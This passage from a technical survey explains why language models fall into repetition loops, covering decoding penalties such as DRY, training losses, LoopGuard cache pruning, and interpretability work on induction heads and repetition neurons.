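$$-\log\bigl(1-\lvert p_n-\lambda\,p_{n-1}\rvert\bigr)$$

Here pₙ is the token's probability in copy n, and training treats the previous copy's probability as fixed. With λ = 0.5, the loss is zero when the token is half as probable in each copy as in the one before. For example, if a token has a probability of 0.4 in one copy, its target in the next is 0.2, and an actual probability of 0.6 gives a loss of 0.51. Half of the training updates use this loss and half use the ordinary one, so that the model can still repeat names and phrases where they belong.

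The table gives results for greedy continuations of Wikipedia passages. Unlikelihood training, from Welleck and colleagues, lowers the probability of tokens and sequences that have already appeared.

| Training | Rep-4 | Repeated sentences | Perplexity | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.2% | 14.5% | 25.68 | 0.34 |
| Unlikelihood | 7.6% | 0.05% | 25.95 | 0.48 |
| DITTO | 22.0% | 2.85% | 24.33 | 0.77 |
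| Human text | 1.1% | 0.01% | – | – |

Unlikelihood training removed more repetition than DITTO, but Xu and colleagues report that its continuations usually had little to do with the opening. Human judges preferred DITTO to ordinary training in 84% of comparisons. Under top-p sampling, they preferred it in 65%, and there was less repetition to remove because text from the ordinarily trained model already had a rep-4 of only 1.4%.

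When a sentence is repeated in the DITTO model's input, the sentence's probability drops quickly with each copy, whereas after unlikelihood training it still rises. DITTO therefore reverses self-reinforcement, at least for whole sentences. But its greedy output still has a rep-4 twenty times the human figure, which suggests that sentence-level self-reinforcement is not the only source of repetition.

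### When sampling can't leave the loop

Sampling ought to escape sooner or later, because some other token always has a chance. Chen and Wang work out how big that chance is. While a loop continues, the context is completely determined, so one can compute the probability of every step in advance. If Qⱼ is the probability of completing copy j, found by multiplying the probabilities of all its tokens, then after k copies

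$$P(\text{at least } m \text{ more copies})=\prod_{j=k}^{k+m-1}Q_j$$

If each token in a ten-token sentence has a probability of 0.99, the probability of one more copy is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, and the probability of ten more copies is about 0.37. If self-reinforcement raises each token's probability to 0.999, the probability of ten more copies rises to about 0.90.

Top-p sampling changes this result. If the loop token's probability reaches p on its own, that token is the only candidate left and its probability becomes exactly 1. For any p above one half, the position is locked when

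$$q\ge p$$

With top-p set to 0.9, both versions of the ten-token sentence are locked at every position and will repeat until the software cuts them off. Min-p locks a position when the second most probable token falls below its cut-off, and greedy decoding locks it whenever the loop token is the most probable. A low temperature makes locking easier. If the software applies a temperature of 0.7 before top-p, an original probability of 0.823 for the loop token is enough to lock a position.

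Chen and Wang tested each of the eleven models on 150 repeated passages, most of them ordinary sentences and the rest dialogue lines, list items and code. Under top-p 0.9, between 71% and 100% of the passages were locked throughout the last ten measured copies, compared with none under pure sampling.

Those percentages describe loops that have already run for a long time. Before a loop locks, it goes through many copies in which the model could still escape. Starting from three copies, the average probability of staying in the loop to the end of the measurement was 70% for Qwen3-8B, 11% for Llama-3.1-8B and under 0.1% for a Qwen model trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1.

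A loop can run to the output limit even without a lock. Chen and Wang had two models write 360 structured texts each, such as lists, tables and data records, with a limit of 3,000 tokens. With the default settings, Qwen3-4B looped to the limit in 59 texts and Llama-3.1-8B in 54. With a temperature of 0.6 and no truncation, where locks are impossible, the numbers were still 53 and 40. When the chance of escape at each copy is tiny, a loop is unlikely to end within 3,000 tokens. A temperature of 1 without truncation reduced the numbers to 24 and 0, but Llama then produced only 47% of the requested items, down from 66%.

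### Penalties on tokens already used

The usual remedy lowers the raw scores of tokens that the text already contains. Subtracting d from a token's score lowers its log-odds by d, provided that the alternatives keep their scores. Under top-p 0.9 a position locks at log-odds of ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20. With a penalty of d it locks at 2.20 + d, and converting back to probabilities gives the new thresholds:

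| Penalty on the loop token | Log-odds needed to lock | Probability needed to lock |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.20 | 0.900 |
| 1 | 3.20 | 0.961 |
| 2 | 4.20 | 0.985 |
| 3 | 5.20 | 0.9945 |

Every model that Chen and Wang measured had median log-odds of about 6 or more after 200 copies, so a fixed penalty of 3 is too small for the typical token. A loop is completely inescapable only when every position is locked, but if the probabilities keep rising, a fixed penalty can only delay that. If the penalty also applies to the alternative tokens, the lock comes sooner than the table suggests.

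A presence penalty subtracts the same amount from the score of every token that has already appeared, however many times it appeared. At a strength of 1, it left 77% to 100% of the passages locked in a loop on ten of the eleven models. On Gemma-2-2B, whose loops were the easiest to break, 19% stayed locked.

A frequency penalty lowers a token's log-odds by a fixed amount for each occurrence, so it grows as the loop continues. If the loop token has log-odds of 12 and the penalty is 0.5 per occurrence, 20 copies bring the log-odds down to 2, and the passage is no longer locked. When this penalty counted occurrences over the full context, no passage was locked by the end. But software often counts only the last 64 tokens, which caps the penalty. With that window, 56% to 99% of the passages stayed locked on the same ten models.

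The full-context version also penalises commas, articles and everything else that good text uses often. In the structured texts, even a strength of 0.1 over 4,096 tokens cut the number of loops that reached the limit to 6 for Qwen and 7 for Llama, but the share of requested items that Llama produced fell from 66% to 43%. The share of valid output in JSON, a data format built from brackets, colons and quotation marks, fell from 27% to 16% for Qwen and from 13% to 4% for Llama. These figures are rough because each setting had only 45 JSON outputs.

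The repetition penalty, the most widely copied of the three, rescales a used token's score instead of subtracting from it. It divides the score by θ if it is positive and multiplies it by θ if it is negative. Hollows (2026), in *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties*, points out that this makes the penalty's strength arbitrary, because adding a constant to all of a model's scores leaves the probabilities unchanged but changes the penalty's effect. If a used token scores 20 and an unused one scores 18, a penalty of θ = 1.3 lowers the used token's score to 15.4, below the unused token's. Subtracting 15 from every score beforehand doesn't change the original probabilities, but the penalty then lowers the used token's score from 5 to 3.8, which is still above the unused token's 3.

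In real models, the share of used tokens with positive scores ranged from 17% for GPT-2 to 95% for a Qwen coding model, so the same setting works differently on each. Presence and frequency penalties avoid this problem because they subtract from the score, which has the same effect wherever zero lies.

Hollows also measured how the penalty affects formatting. The Qwen coding model had to write JSON that followed 200 real-world templates. Without a penalty, 97% of its outputs were valid, compared with 95.5% at θ = 1.1 and 23% at θ = 1.3. JSON requires the same brackets and quotation marks over and over, and the penalty lowers their scores as it does for any other used token. Applying the penalty to log-probabilities instead of raw scores brought validity back to 97% at θ = 1.3. But this version suppresses less repetition at the same θ, and on six of seven models no setting could match the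 original's strength at 1.3.

A repetition penalty can damage code and ordinary sentences as well as data formats. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) reports that with a penalty of 1.3, one model ran to the length limit in 22 of 30 attempts at a programming task, and its syntax got worse and worse. It also began to write "I cannot help with thus", because the penalty had made the normal ending of the phrase less likely.

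A penalty of 1.1 is much safer, but in Chen and Wang's tests with the 64-token window, it left 98% of Qwen3-4B's passages locked in a loop. When the model wrote freely, though, the same penalty reduced the number of loops in 500 texts from 78 to 24. A penalty too weak to break an established loop can apparently still prevent many loops from forming.

### Blocking and matching whole sequences

N-gram blocking forbids any token that would complete an n-gram already in the text. With n = 4, no run of four tokens can occur twice, which prevents verbatim loops but also stops the model from repeating any name that takes four or more tokens.

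DRY, short for "Don't Repeat Yourself", looks for the same kind of repetition but penalises it gradually. It checks whether the end of the text matches an earlier passage and penalises the token that would extend the match. For a match of n tokens, the penalty is

$$\lambda\,b^{\,n-L}\qquad\text{for } n\ge L$$

and the usual settings are λ = 0.8, b = 1.75 and L = 2. Suppose a story begins *The keeper opened the door. The keeper opened the*, and count each word and full stop as one token. The last four tokens match the opening, so "door" gets a penalty of 0.8 × 1.75², or 2.45. If the model writes it anyway and reaches the same point in a third copy, the match is ten tokens long and the penalty is 70, far more than the log-odds of any loop in the measurements above.

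Weidmann and colleagues, who include DRY's inventor, compared these methods on Llama-3-70B. The repetition rate is again the share of tokens that extend a repeated run of at least four tokens. MT-Bench scores conversations out of 10, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| Method | Repetition rate | MT-Bench | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.088 | 8.95 | 79.2% | 92.1% |
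| Repetition penalty | 0.065 | 8.61 | 76.8% | 88.4% |
| N-gram blocking | 0.035 | 8.12 | 71.4% | 81.2% |
| DRY | 0.042 | 8.97 | 79.1% | 92.0% |

On three smaller models, DRY cut the repetition rate by 47%. A control that penalised random tokens equally often had almost no effect, so the reduction came from DRY's matching of repeated sequences. Human judges compared DRY with a repetition penalty of 1.15 and preferred DRY's formatting in 64% of pairs and the repetition penalty's in 8%. Some noted that the repetition penalty had broken bulleted lists.

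DRY protects formatting with "sequence breakers", normally line breaks, colons, quotation marks and asterisks. A match can't extend back past a breaker, and DRY never penalises the breakers themselves. In one test, the share of steps at which DRY penalised a token that the format required was 28.4% without breakers and 1.2% with them.

The breakers also limit how strongly DRY can penalize a loop, as Chen and Wang identified. If the longest stretch of a loop without a breaker has g tokens, no match can be longer than g − 1 tokens, so the penalty stops growing. It never exceeds 4.3 for g = 6 or 13.1 for g = 8. In a record such as *"name": "Ann"*, the stretches may be a single token long, and then DRY applies no penalty.

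They tested this by inserting colons into repeated sentences. Under DRY, 61% of the sentences stayed locked with a colon after every six tokens, but only 0.2% did with one after every eight. None stayed locked with semicolons, which aren't breakers. When six models wrote freely with DRY, 199 loops still appeared, all with a g of 7 or less. Removing the breakers would end these loops, but it cut the share of valid JSON from 31% to 18% on Qwen3-4B and from 27% to 11% on Llama-3.1-8B.

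The repair counts copies instead of measuring the length of a match. It takes the last 24 tokens, including breakers, and counts how often the same next token has already followed that sequence. From the second time on, the penalty is 0.8 × 3^(c−2), where c is the count, so it rises from 0.8 to 21.6 by the fifth time, whatever punctuation the loop contains. Adding this count term to DRY reduced loops in 1,800 structured texts by five models from 167 to 34. The number that reached the length limit fell from 150 to zero.

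Chen and Wang also found a drawback that does not appear in the Llama-3-70B results. MATH-500 is a set of harder mathematics problems, and "count only" means the count term without DRY's own penalty.

| Model and test | Default | DRY | DRY with count term | Count only, change from default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 94.4% | 91.9% | 92.3% | −0.6 points |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 83.0% | 68.8% | 69.4% | +0.2 points |
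| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 83.4% | 78.3% | 78.3% | −0.2 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 50.2% | 38.8% | 39.4% | −1.0 points |

A derivation has to copy expressions from line to line, and DRY starts to penalise copying after very short matches. In one case Qwen derived (a+5)(b+2) but gave (a+5)(a+2) as its final answer. Weidmann and colleagues let DRY look back only 1,024 tokens, whereas Chen and Wang used 4,096. That difference explains only part of the disagreement, because the shorter range recovered just 5 of the 14 points that Qwen had lost on MATH-500. Model size may explain the rest. Harder problems can't explain all of it, since Llama-3.1-8B also lost five points on GSM8K, where the 70-billion-parameter model lost nothing.

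The count term alone seems better for reasoning. It left 92 loops in the 1,800 structured texts, but only one reached the limit. It pushes a model towards new items less strongly, and on four of the five models the share of requested items that appeared in the texts was 4 to 7 percentage points lower than with DRY.

All these methods interfere when a user wants exact repetition, such as a chorus after every verse. Qwen3-4B completed 126 of 160 copying tasks with its default settings, 76 with the count term alone, 29 with DRY and 18 with both. In tasks that required the same note in every record, the models inserted extra spaces into the later copies, which avoided DRY's penalty. Some loops also turn into near-copies that exact matching misses. When the count term was added to DRY, the share of Qwen's texts that had no verbatim loop but consisted mostly of near-duplicate lines rose from 8.9%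 to 12.2%, although the total share of repetitive texts fell from 21.1% to 14.4%.

### Hiding the loop from the model

If repeated text in the context feeds a loop, removing that text should end it. A language model caches its internal representations of earlier tokens so that it needn't compute them again, and it uses this cache at every step. *LoopGuard* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) deletes the repeated stretch from the cache but leaves the written text unchanged.

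LoopGuard detects a loop by checking the last 256 tokens for three signs: few distinct tokens, text that compresses very well, and a top prediction with a probability above 0.9 for several steps in a row. If at least two are present and the repetition persists, it rebuilds the cache from the first 32 tokens, a small sample of the older text, and the recent tokens that aren't part of the loop. The instructions usually come first, so some of them stay in the cache.

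The tests ran two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B, with greedy decoding on prompts designed to cause loops. With a normal cache, 93.5% to 100% of the texts looped. LoopGuard reduced this to between 1.3% and 2.7%, with about five interventions per text. A version that pruned the cache constantly still looped in 79.8% of cases, so the timing of the pruning mattered. On a question-answering test with long documents, the score was 53.6 with LoopGuard and 50.5 with the full cache, so the deletions did no measurable harm there.

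These results are good evidence that the context sustains the loop, since the network and the decoding rule stayed the same. They are weaker evidence that LoopGuard is the best remedy, because Xu, Wu and colleagues compared it with other ways of managing the cache but not with DRY or any other penalty. They also count a text as a loop only if it runs almost to the 2,500-token limit, so they would miss repetitive texts that end earlier. Half of the prompts asked for JSON, but the main results give only the length and variety of the output, not its correctness. Like DRY, the detector may miss a point that the model repeats in different words.

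## The parts of the network that copy earlier text

LoopGuard ends most loops by removing the repeated text from the model's cache, which suggests that some part of the network reads that text and copies it. Researchers have found several parts that may do this, but showing that a part causes a loop is harder than finding one that is active during it.

### Induction heads

An attention head gives a weight to every token in the context so far. It adds information from those tokens, in proportion to their weights, to the network's representation of the current token. The model uses that representation to predict the next token.

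Large models have hundreds of heads, arranged in layers that run one after another. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe a circuit of two heads that completes patterns of the form A B … A with B. Take their example, "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", where A is "cat" and B is "sat":

1. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token into the token after it. The representation of "sat" now includes the fact that "cat" came just before.
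2. When the text reaches the second "cat", a head in a later layer gives a high weight to any token that followed an earlier "cat". Here that is "sat". This second head is the induction head.
3. The induction head raises the score of "sat" as the next token.

If the model writes "sat", the same steps then promote "on", so the circuit can reproduce a whole sentence one token at a time. The particular tokens don't matter. Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by testing heads on repeated sequences of random tokens. This fits Xu and colleagues' finding that even random strings become more probable when repeated.

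Copying helps the model repeat names and set phrases, and continue the pattern set by several worked examples in a prompt. Using the context this way is called in-context learning. But the circuit as described doesn't check whether a match is worth continuing or whether the model wrote the earlier passage itself, so a sentence the model has just repeated by accident matches as well as a name does.

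Olsson and colleagues switched off induction heads in small models, and in-context learning fell sharply. For large models, their evidence was mostly correlational. In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) switched off heads in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 of them. They gave the model ten labelled strings, some with a pattern (such as XHXH) and some without (such as ZEWF), and asked it to label another. Switching off the three strongest induction heads reduced the share of patterned strings that the model recognised by 75–77%. When they switched off more heads, the model's output began to break down. Removing induction heads is therefore not a practical way to stop loops, because the model also needs them for other tasks.

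### Repetition neurons

Each layer also has a feed-forward part made up of neurons, each of which produces a single number, its activation. Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, looked for neurons that become more active when a text starts to repeat. They collected 1,000 repetitive texts from each of four models with 1.8 to 3 billion parameters, three English and one Japanese. In each text they marked the point where the repeated phrase began for the second time. They then compared each neuron's average activation over the 30 tokens after that point with its average over the 30 tokens before:

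$$\Delta_n=\bar a_n^{\,\text{after}}-\bar a_n^{\,\text{before}}$$

Only a few neurons had a large difference, and the activation of those with the largest differences kept rising as the repetition went on. In all four models, the last layer had the most of these neurons, with a second, smaller peak in the middle layers. Hiraoka and Inui suggest that the neurons in the middle layers detect repetition and those in the last layer produce it.

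So far this shows only that the neurons are active during repetition. They could respond to it without contributing to it. Similarly, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, concludes that a high attention weight is not enough to show that a head matters to the output, and that researchers have to change the head and see what happens.

Hiraoka and Inui did intervene, setting the repetition neurons to zero in 100 new texts per model from the point where the repetition had begun. This reduced the number of repetitive texts by up to 25%, or 35% with the best settings, and switching off random neurons had less effect. In one text, Gemma-2B had been listing parts of a house ("The garage? The driveway?") and kept repeating "The driveway?". With 600 neurons off, it ended the list and continued in ordinary sentences. The neurons therefore have some causal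 role. Hiraoka and Inui attribute roughly 30% of the repetition problem to them, but the true share could be higher or lower. Other parts of the network may compensate when these neurons are off, which would make their normal role look too small. Some loops may also have ended only because the intervention disturbed the text, although the comparison with random neurons makes this less likely to be the whole explanation.

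The opposite experiment is harder to interpret. Adding 1 to the activation of each repetition neuron made normal texts repetitive, but doing the same to random neurons also produced many repetitive texts, though fewer. A network may tend to repeat itself when almost anything in it goes wrong. One example suggests a more specific effect. Gemma-2B was writing about kitchen sinks when the repetition neurons were activated, and it finished its sentence, then copied sentences from before the intervention.

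Doan and colleagues, including Hiraoka and Inui, found evidence against the division into detectors and producers. In the pattern-labelling test, switching off repetition neurons in the late layers lowered recognition of patterned strings by up to 60%, while switching off those in the middle layers had only a modest effect. If the middle neurons were the main detectors, switching them off should have had the larger effect. Switching them off still reduced repetition in generated text, which makes them a better target than induction heads for reducing loops without losing in-context learning.

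### Repetition features

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, worked with features instead of neurons, on the view that one neuron often mixes several concepts. They used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rewrite a layer's activity x as a sum of a few directions chosen from many thousands:

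$$x\approx b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,W_i$$

Each direction Wᵢ is a feature, fᵢ(x) is how strongly it is present, and b is a constant. Adding a multiple of Wᵢ to the layer's activity strengthens that feature.

Yao and colleagues chose layers by giving GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B inputs such as "He hit Jack Jack Jack Jack" and measuring how much each layer contributed to predicting another "Jack" over "Jackson". Middle and final layers contributed most. They then strengthened the features in the chosen layers one at a time, and classed a feature as a repetition feature if the model's answers reached a repetition score of 0.4. Features that appeared on more than one set of questions mostly concerned names, times and mathematics.

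The table gives scores for layer 29 of Llama-3.1-8B on three sets of questions. The first set asks for lists.

| Intervention | Lists | Academic questions | Simple questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Ordinary features strengthened | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Repetition features strengthened | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Repetition features switched off | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.14 |

The third row is weaker evidence than the last, because a feature qualified as a repetition feature only if strengthening it produced repetition. Yao and colleagues didn't select features by the effect of switching them off, which is what the last row measures. Switching them off reduced repetition in lists, where the model repeated itself most, and made almost no difference elsewhere. The score is also a poor measure of loops, because it is based on how often single tokens recur. A feature for names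 could raise it just by making the model mention the same person more often.

### Two ways into the same loop

Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, tested the assumption in all this work that repetition is one problem. They cut 16,000 human-written sentences to their first 50 characters and had Pythia-1.4B continue each one with greedy decoding. In 82% of cases the model produced a repetition, which they defined as a cycle of more than one token that occurs at least twice.

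They then built two prompts for each loop. The natural prompt was the ordinary text that had led up to the loop, and the induced prompt was only the repeated phrase, written twice. Both prompts made the model produce the same loop, so any difference inside the network had to come from how the loop arose.

After natural prompts, the model gave the repeated tokens a high probability from the first cycle. After induced prompts, the probability started much lower and rose sharply at about the second cycle. By the later cycles, it was high after both kinds of prompt. The experiment's design may explain part of the early gap. Greedy decoding had produced each phrase from its natural prompt, so the phrase consisted of the model's top predictions in that context. The induced prompt removed the text that had made the phrase probable.

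Mahaut and Franzon also translated each attention head's output into scores for the next token, and compared the token that would continue the loop with the most likely token that would break it. Two heads, in layers 4 and 9, favoured the continuing token after both natural and induced prompts. With natural prompts, their effect peaked only at the second cycle, once the context contained two copies of the phrase. Another head, in layer 8, favoured the continuing token after natural prompts but the breaking token after induced ones, and one in layer 10 favoured the continuing token only after induced prompts. Many heads weakly favoured the continuing token in natural loops, while in induced loops most were close to neutral and a few favoured the breaking token, more strongly with each cycle.

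Top-p sampling also affected the two kinds of loop differently. When the prompt already contained several copies, induced loops mostly kept their wording even at a high p, while natural loops more often changed theirs. In one example, greedy decoding looped on a download notice for a Mortal Kombat film. After the natural prompt, a p of 0.2 gave a loop about a Justice League film, and a p of 0.6 gave an ordinary sentence. After the induced prompt, the Mortal Kombat loop continued even at a p of 1.

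These results make a single cause unlikely. Mahaut and Franzon suggest that many parts of the network support an ordinary loop when it starts, and that the copying heads begin to contribute once there are two copies to match. If so, a remedy aimed only at the copying heads might act too late to stop the repetition from starting. But Mahaut and Franzon only examined the heads' outputs and didn't switch any heads off, so they can't say whether either kind of loop depends on the heads that favour it.

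The difference also varies with model size. In Pythia-70M, which repeated itself after 98.9% of openings, the same two heads dominated in both conditions. Pythia-6.9B was more like the 1.4-billion-parameter model and looped about as often, at 83.1%. However, Mahaut and Franzon ran Pythia-6.9B at reduced numerical precision and on fewer prompts.

The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar division and adds when each mechanism appears. According to the survey, the copying circuit develops late in training, whereas natural loops appear very early, as a fallback in which attention collapses onto tokens that carry little information, such as line breaks. If this is right, models can loop before they have a copying circuit.

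### Editing single neurons

The most direct way to test whether a part of the network causes looping is to change it permanently and see whether whole texts still loop. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, a paper from the company EdgeRunner AI, applies this test to four Gemma 4 models, which tend to loop when they write long factual lists. The paper distinguishes tight loops, in which the model repeats a short phrase exactly, from soft loops, in which it keeps numbering a list but gives the same answer each time. When asked for the 88 constellations, the smallest model, E2B, got most of the first 47 right and then wrote "Volans" for all the rest.

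The researchers estimated how much each neuron raised the probability of the looping token, then edited the ones that raised it most. In E2B, switching off the top three neurons in layer 10 reduced the number of loops in 128 texts from 13 to 4. Reversing the sign of just one of the three, so that it pushed the output in the opposite direction, removed all 13 loops.

That result comes from the prompts used to choose the edit. On 96 new texts, the same one-neuron edit reduced loops only from 6 to 4. It fixed five and caused three new ones, which is no clear improvement. Before running the new texts, the researchers had chosen a two-neuron edit as their main one for E2B, because its worst loss on a general benchmark was 0.7 points, compared with 2.6 for the one-neuron edit. They chose larger edits for the other models. They compared each with five random edits of the same size and type. In the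 26B model, which routes each token to a few of its many sub-networks, called experts, they disabled experts instead of neurons.

| Model | Parts edited | Loops in 96 new texts | Fewer loops than all five random edits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 2 neurons | 6 → 1 | Only with reasoning off |
| E4B | 3 neurons | 18 → 2 | Yes |
| 26B | 3 experts | 9 → 6 | No |
| 31B | 1,062 neurons | 13 → 3 | Only with reasoning on |

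The E4B result is the strongest evidence that particular neurons help cause loops. For the 26B model, there is no good evidence that the chosen experts matter more than random ones. Even the successful results cover few prompts, because all the loops in the new texts came from reworded versions of four earlier prompts. The two completely new prompts produced no loops, with or without the edits.

The researchers also did not find a fixed set of looping neurons. When they repeated the ranking on different loops from the same prompt, the average rank correlation was 0.06 for E4B and 0.12 for 31B, so a neuron's rank in one loop barely predicted its rank in another.

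In E2B, the effect of an intervention on one token can also be misleading. In one of its loops, the model gave "Scor", the start of "Scorpius", a probability of 0.99997. Switching off the feed-forward part of layer 13 lowered this to 0.017, and switching off parts of layers 14 and 15 lowered it even further. By the usual standard, those layers cause the token. Yet removing loop-promoting neurons from layer 15 made the looping worse, because the model settled on a different constellation. Intervening on the layer 10 neuron stopped the loops but changed the probability of "Scor" at that position by less than 0.0001. The researchers think the neuron's small push adds up over hundreds of tokens and steers the text towards a loop before the loop begins. The parts of the network that produce a repeated word can therefore differ from the parts that lead the model into repetition.

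The edits caused no statistically detectable losses on general benchmarks, but E2B's lists got worse. The two-neuron edit reduced the share of required items it produced from 80% to 70%, and fewer texts reached a natural end. In a similar test on Qwen3.5-4B, editing 100 neurons removed the repetition from 111 of 181 looping texts, though 54 of those 111 still ran to the length limit. The edit also introduced repetition in 34 other texts.

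The larger Gemma models had a related problem when they could write up to 4,000 or 8,000 tokens. On three difficult prompts, the edit reduced the number of the 31B model's texts with tight loops from 24 to 10 out of 48. But the number in which the model kept correcting itself until it ran out of tokens rose from 6 to 26, and the number it finished fell from 16 to 10.

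## Repetition in the training text and in the training objective

Training sets the weights of the copying heads and of the neurons that push a text towards a loop. Researchers have attributed repetition to the training text or to the loss, which scores the model's predictions. Some argue that the loss causes repetition because it scores one token at a time and never a whole text. Others argue that the model learns to repeat from human writing, where repetition is common and usually harmless, and then repeats too much.

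### What the ordinary loss leaves out

Welleck and colleagues attribute repetition to two flaws in the training loss. In their model's greedy continuations of validation text, 43% of the n-grams were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human continuations. The model's top predictions also used about 40% fewer distinct words than the real text. The first flaw is that the loss depends only on the probability of the true next word, while greedy decoding picks whichever word ranks first. If the true word has a probability of 0.4, the loss is 0.92 whether the most likely other word has a probability of 0.1 or 0.5, but greedy decoding picks the true word only in the first case. The second flaw is that the loss only scores predictions that follow human text, so it never penalises loops in text the model generates itself.

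Their remedy, unlikelihood training, adds a penalty for predicting words that have already appeared. At the level of single tokens, the loss is

$$-\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})-\alpha\sum_{c\in C_t}\log\bigl(1-p(c\mid x_{<t})\bigr)$$

where C_t holds every token in the context except the true next one, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the context is *the keeper opened the door and the*, the true next word is "lamp", and the model gives "keeper" 0.3, "door" 0.2 and "lamp" 0.1. The ordinary loss is 2.30. With α = 1, "keeper" and "door" add 0.36 and 0.22.

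This penalty also lowers probabilities that were already correct. Suppose that in some context an earlier word comes next half the time, and a new word the other half. The ordinary loss is lowest when the model gives the earlier word a probability of 0.5, but the combined loss with α = 1 is lowest at one third. Token-level unlikelihood training therefore teaches the model to underestimate repeats, so its success doesn't prove that ordinary training had overestimated them.

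The sequence-level version of the loss is computed on text the model generates. The model continues a 50-token opening for 100 tokens by greedy decoding, and the loss adds −log(1 − p) for each token in a repeated n-gram, where p is the probability the model gave that token. Welleck and colleagues trained the model for 1,500 more updates and used this loss in about half of them.

| Training | Rep-4, greedy | Rep-4, beam search | Top prediction is among the previous 128 words | Perplexity |
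|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.2% | 52.3% | 62.7% | 25.64 |
| Token-level | 28.3% | 33.6% | 57.7% | 26.91 |
| Sequence-level | 13.7% | 1.9% | 60.9% | 25.42 |
| Both | 5.8% | 1.3% | 55.9% | 26.72 |
| Human text | 0.6% | 0.6% | 48.7% | – |

The sequence-level row is the best evidence for their case. Perplexity hardly changed, and when the model predicted the next word of human text, its top prediction was a recent word almost as often as before, but repetition under beam search nearly disappeared. So two models can have almost the same ordinary loss but differ greatly in how much they loop. The method also cut rep-4 from 0.51 to 0.04 in a pretrained GPT-2.

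Crowdworkers preferred the model with both kinds of training to the ordinary one in 82% of comparisons when both used beam search. When the ordinary model used top-p sampling instead, they preferred it to the ordinary one in 59%, which was not statistically significant. A smaller group of language researchers preferred it in 83%.

### Exposure bias

With teacher forcing, a model learns to predict each word from the human-written words before it, but when it generates text, it predicts from words it wrote itself. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. They worry that one odd word creates a slightly unfamiliar context, which leads to another odd word, until the text becomes incoherent.

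Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, put bounds on the damage by treating writing as the imitation of an expert. If the model's average error per token is ε when the expert supplies the context, its total error R over T tokens of its own writing satisfies

$$T\varepsilon\le R\le T^2\varepsilon$$

R is at its lower bound when errors do no further harm, and at its upper bound when each error spoils everything after it. Arora and colleagues measured R for the smallest GPT-2 on texts of up to 512 tokens, with a fine-tuned GPT-2 standing in for the expert. Greedy decoding produced 61% more error than the lower bound, beam search 70% and plain sampling 39%. Their rep-4 scores were 0.90, 0.81 and 0.19, respectively. Arora and colleagues conclude that accumulated errors probably explain the repetition.

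That conclusion has two problems. An excess of 61% is small compared with the upper bound, which would allow hundreds of times the minimum. The direction of causation is also unclear. A loop is itself a context unlike human writing, so any looping text could show a large excess, whatever started the loop.

In *Relating Neural Text Degeneration to Exposure Bias*, Chiang and Chen (2021) looked at what GPT-2 writes before a loop begins. They compared 50 such passages with human continuations of the same openings, without knowing which was which, and identified the machine's version 78% of the time. GPT-2's internal states had also moved away from those that real text produces. They conclude that exposure bias is probably part of the cause. But text from greedy decoding tends to be bland from its first words even when the model's probabilities are good, so being able to identify the machine's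 passage doesn't show that an error started the loop.

The main evidence against exposure bias comes from *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (2019). If a model's own text makes what it writes next worse, it should write better after a human passage than after one of its own. He, Zhang and colleagues trained a model on WikiText-103, gave it both kinds of passage and used BLEU to compare the continuations with real text. The score after human passages was between 0.998 and 1.003 times the score after the model's own, with no steady increase as the passages grew from 20 to 60 tokens. The test could detect damage, because shuffling the words of the human passages produced ratios of 1.06 to 1.10. Even after a string of random words, the model soon returned to recognisable English.

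However, He and colleagues used plain sampling, which seldom produces loops. Their results show that errors do little lasting harm under sampling, but not what happens under greedy decoding.

Exposure bias can't be the whole cause, because models overpredict repeats even when the context is entirely human-written and so contains none of their own errors. Welleck and colleagues used human contexts in their first measurements, which found the gap of 62% to 49%, although a perfect model would also show part of that gap. Guan and Huang (2023), in *Mitigating the Learning Bias towards Repetition by Self-Contrastive Training for Open-Ended Generation*, trained GPT-2 from scratch on 1,000 passages. Early in training, at about 90% of positions, the model's top prediction was a word already in the human context. When the loss on new text reached its minimum, the usual point to stop training, the model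 still predicted repeats much more often than they occurred.

### Words that many other words lead to

*A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation* argues that models repeat themselves because of the human language they are trained on, in which too many words lead back to the same few words. A word's inflow is the sum of its probabilities of following each word in the vocabulary. In this invented example, each row gives the probabilities for the next word.

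| Current word | and | sea | lamp | door | End of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| and | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| sea | 0.8 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| lamp | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| door | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Inflow | 2.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | – |

The chance that "and" appears again two words after "and" is 3 × 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.72. If every word instead led to each of the other three with probability 0.3, every inflow would be 0.9 and the chance of repeating "and" two words later would be 0.27.

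The paper sums such returns over loops of every length k in what it calls the average repetition probability:

$$R=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{\operatorname{tr}(B^{2k})}{(\zeta n)^k}$$

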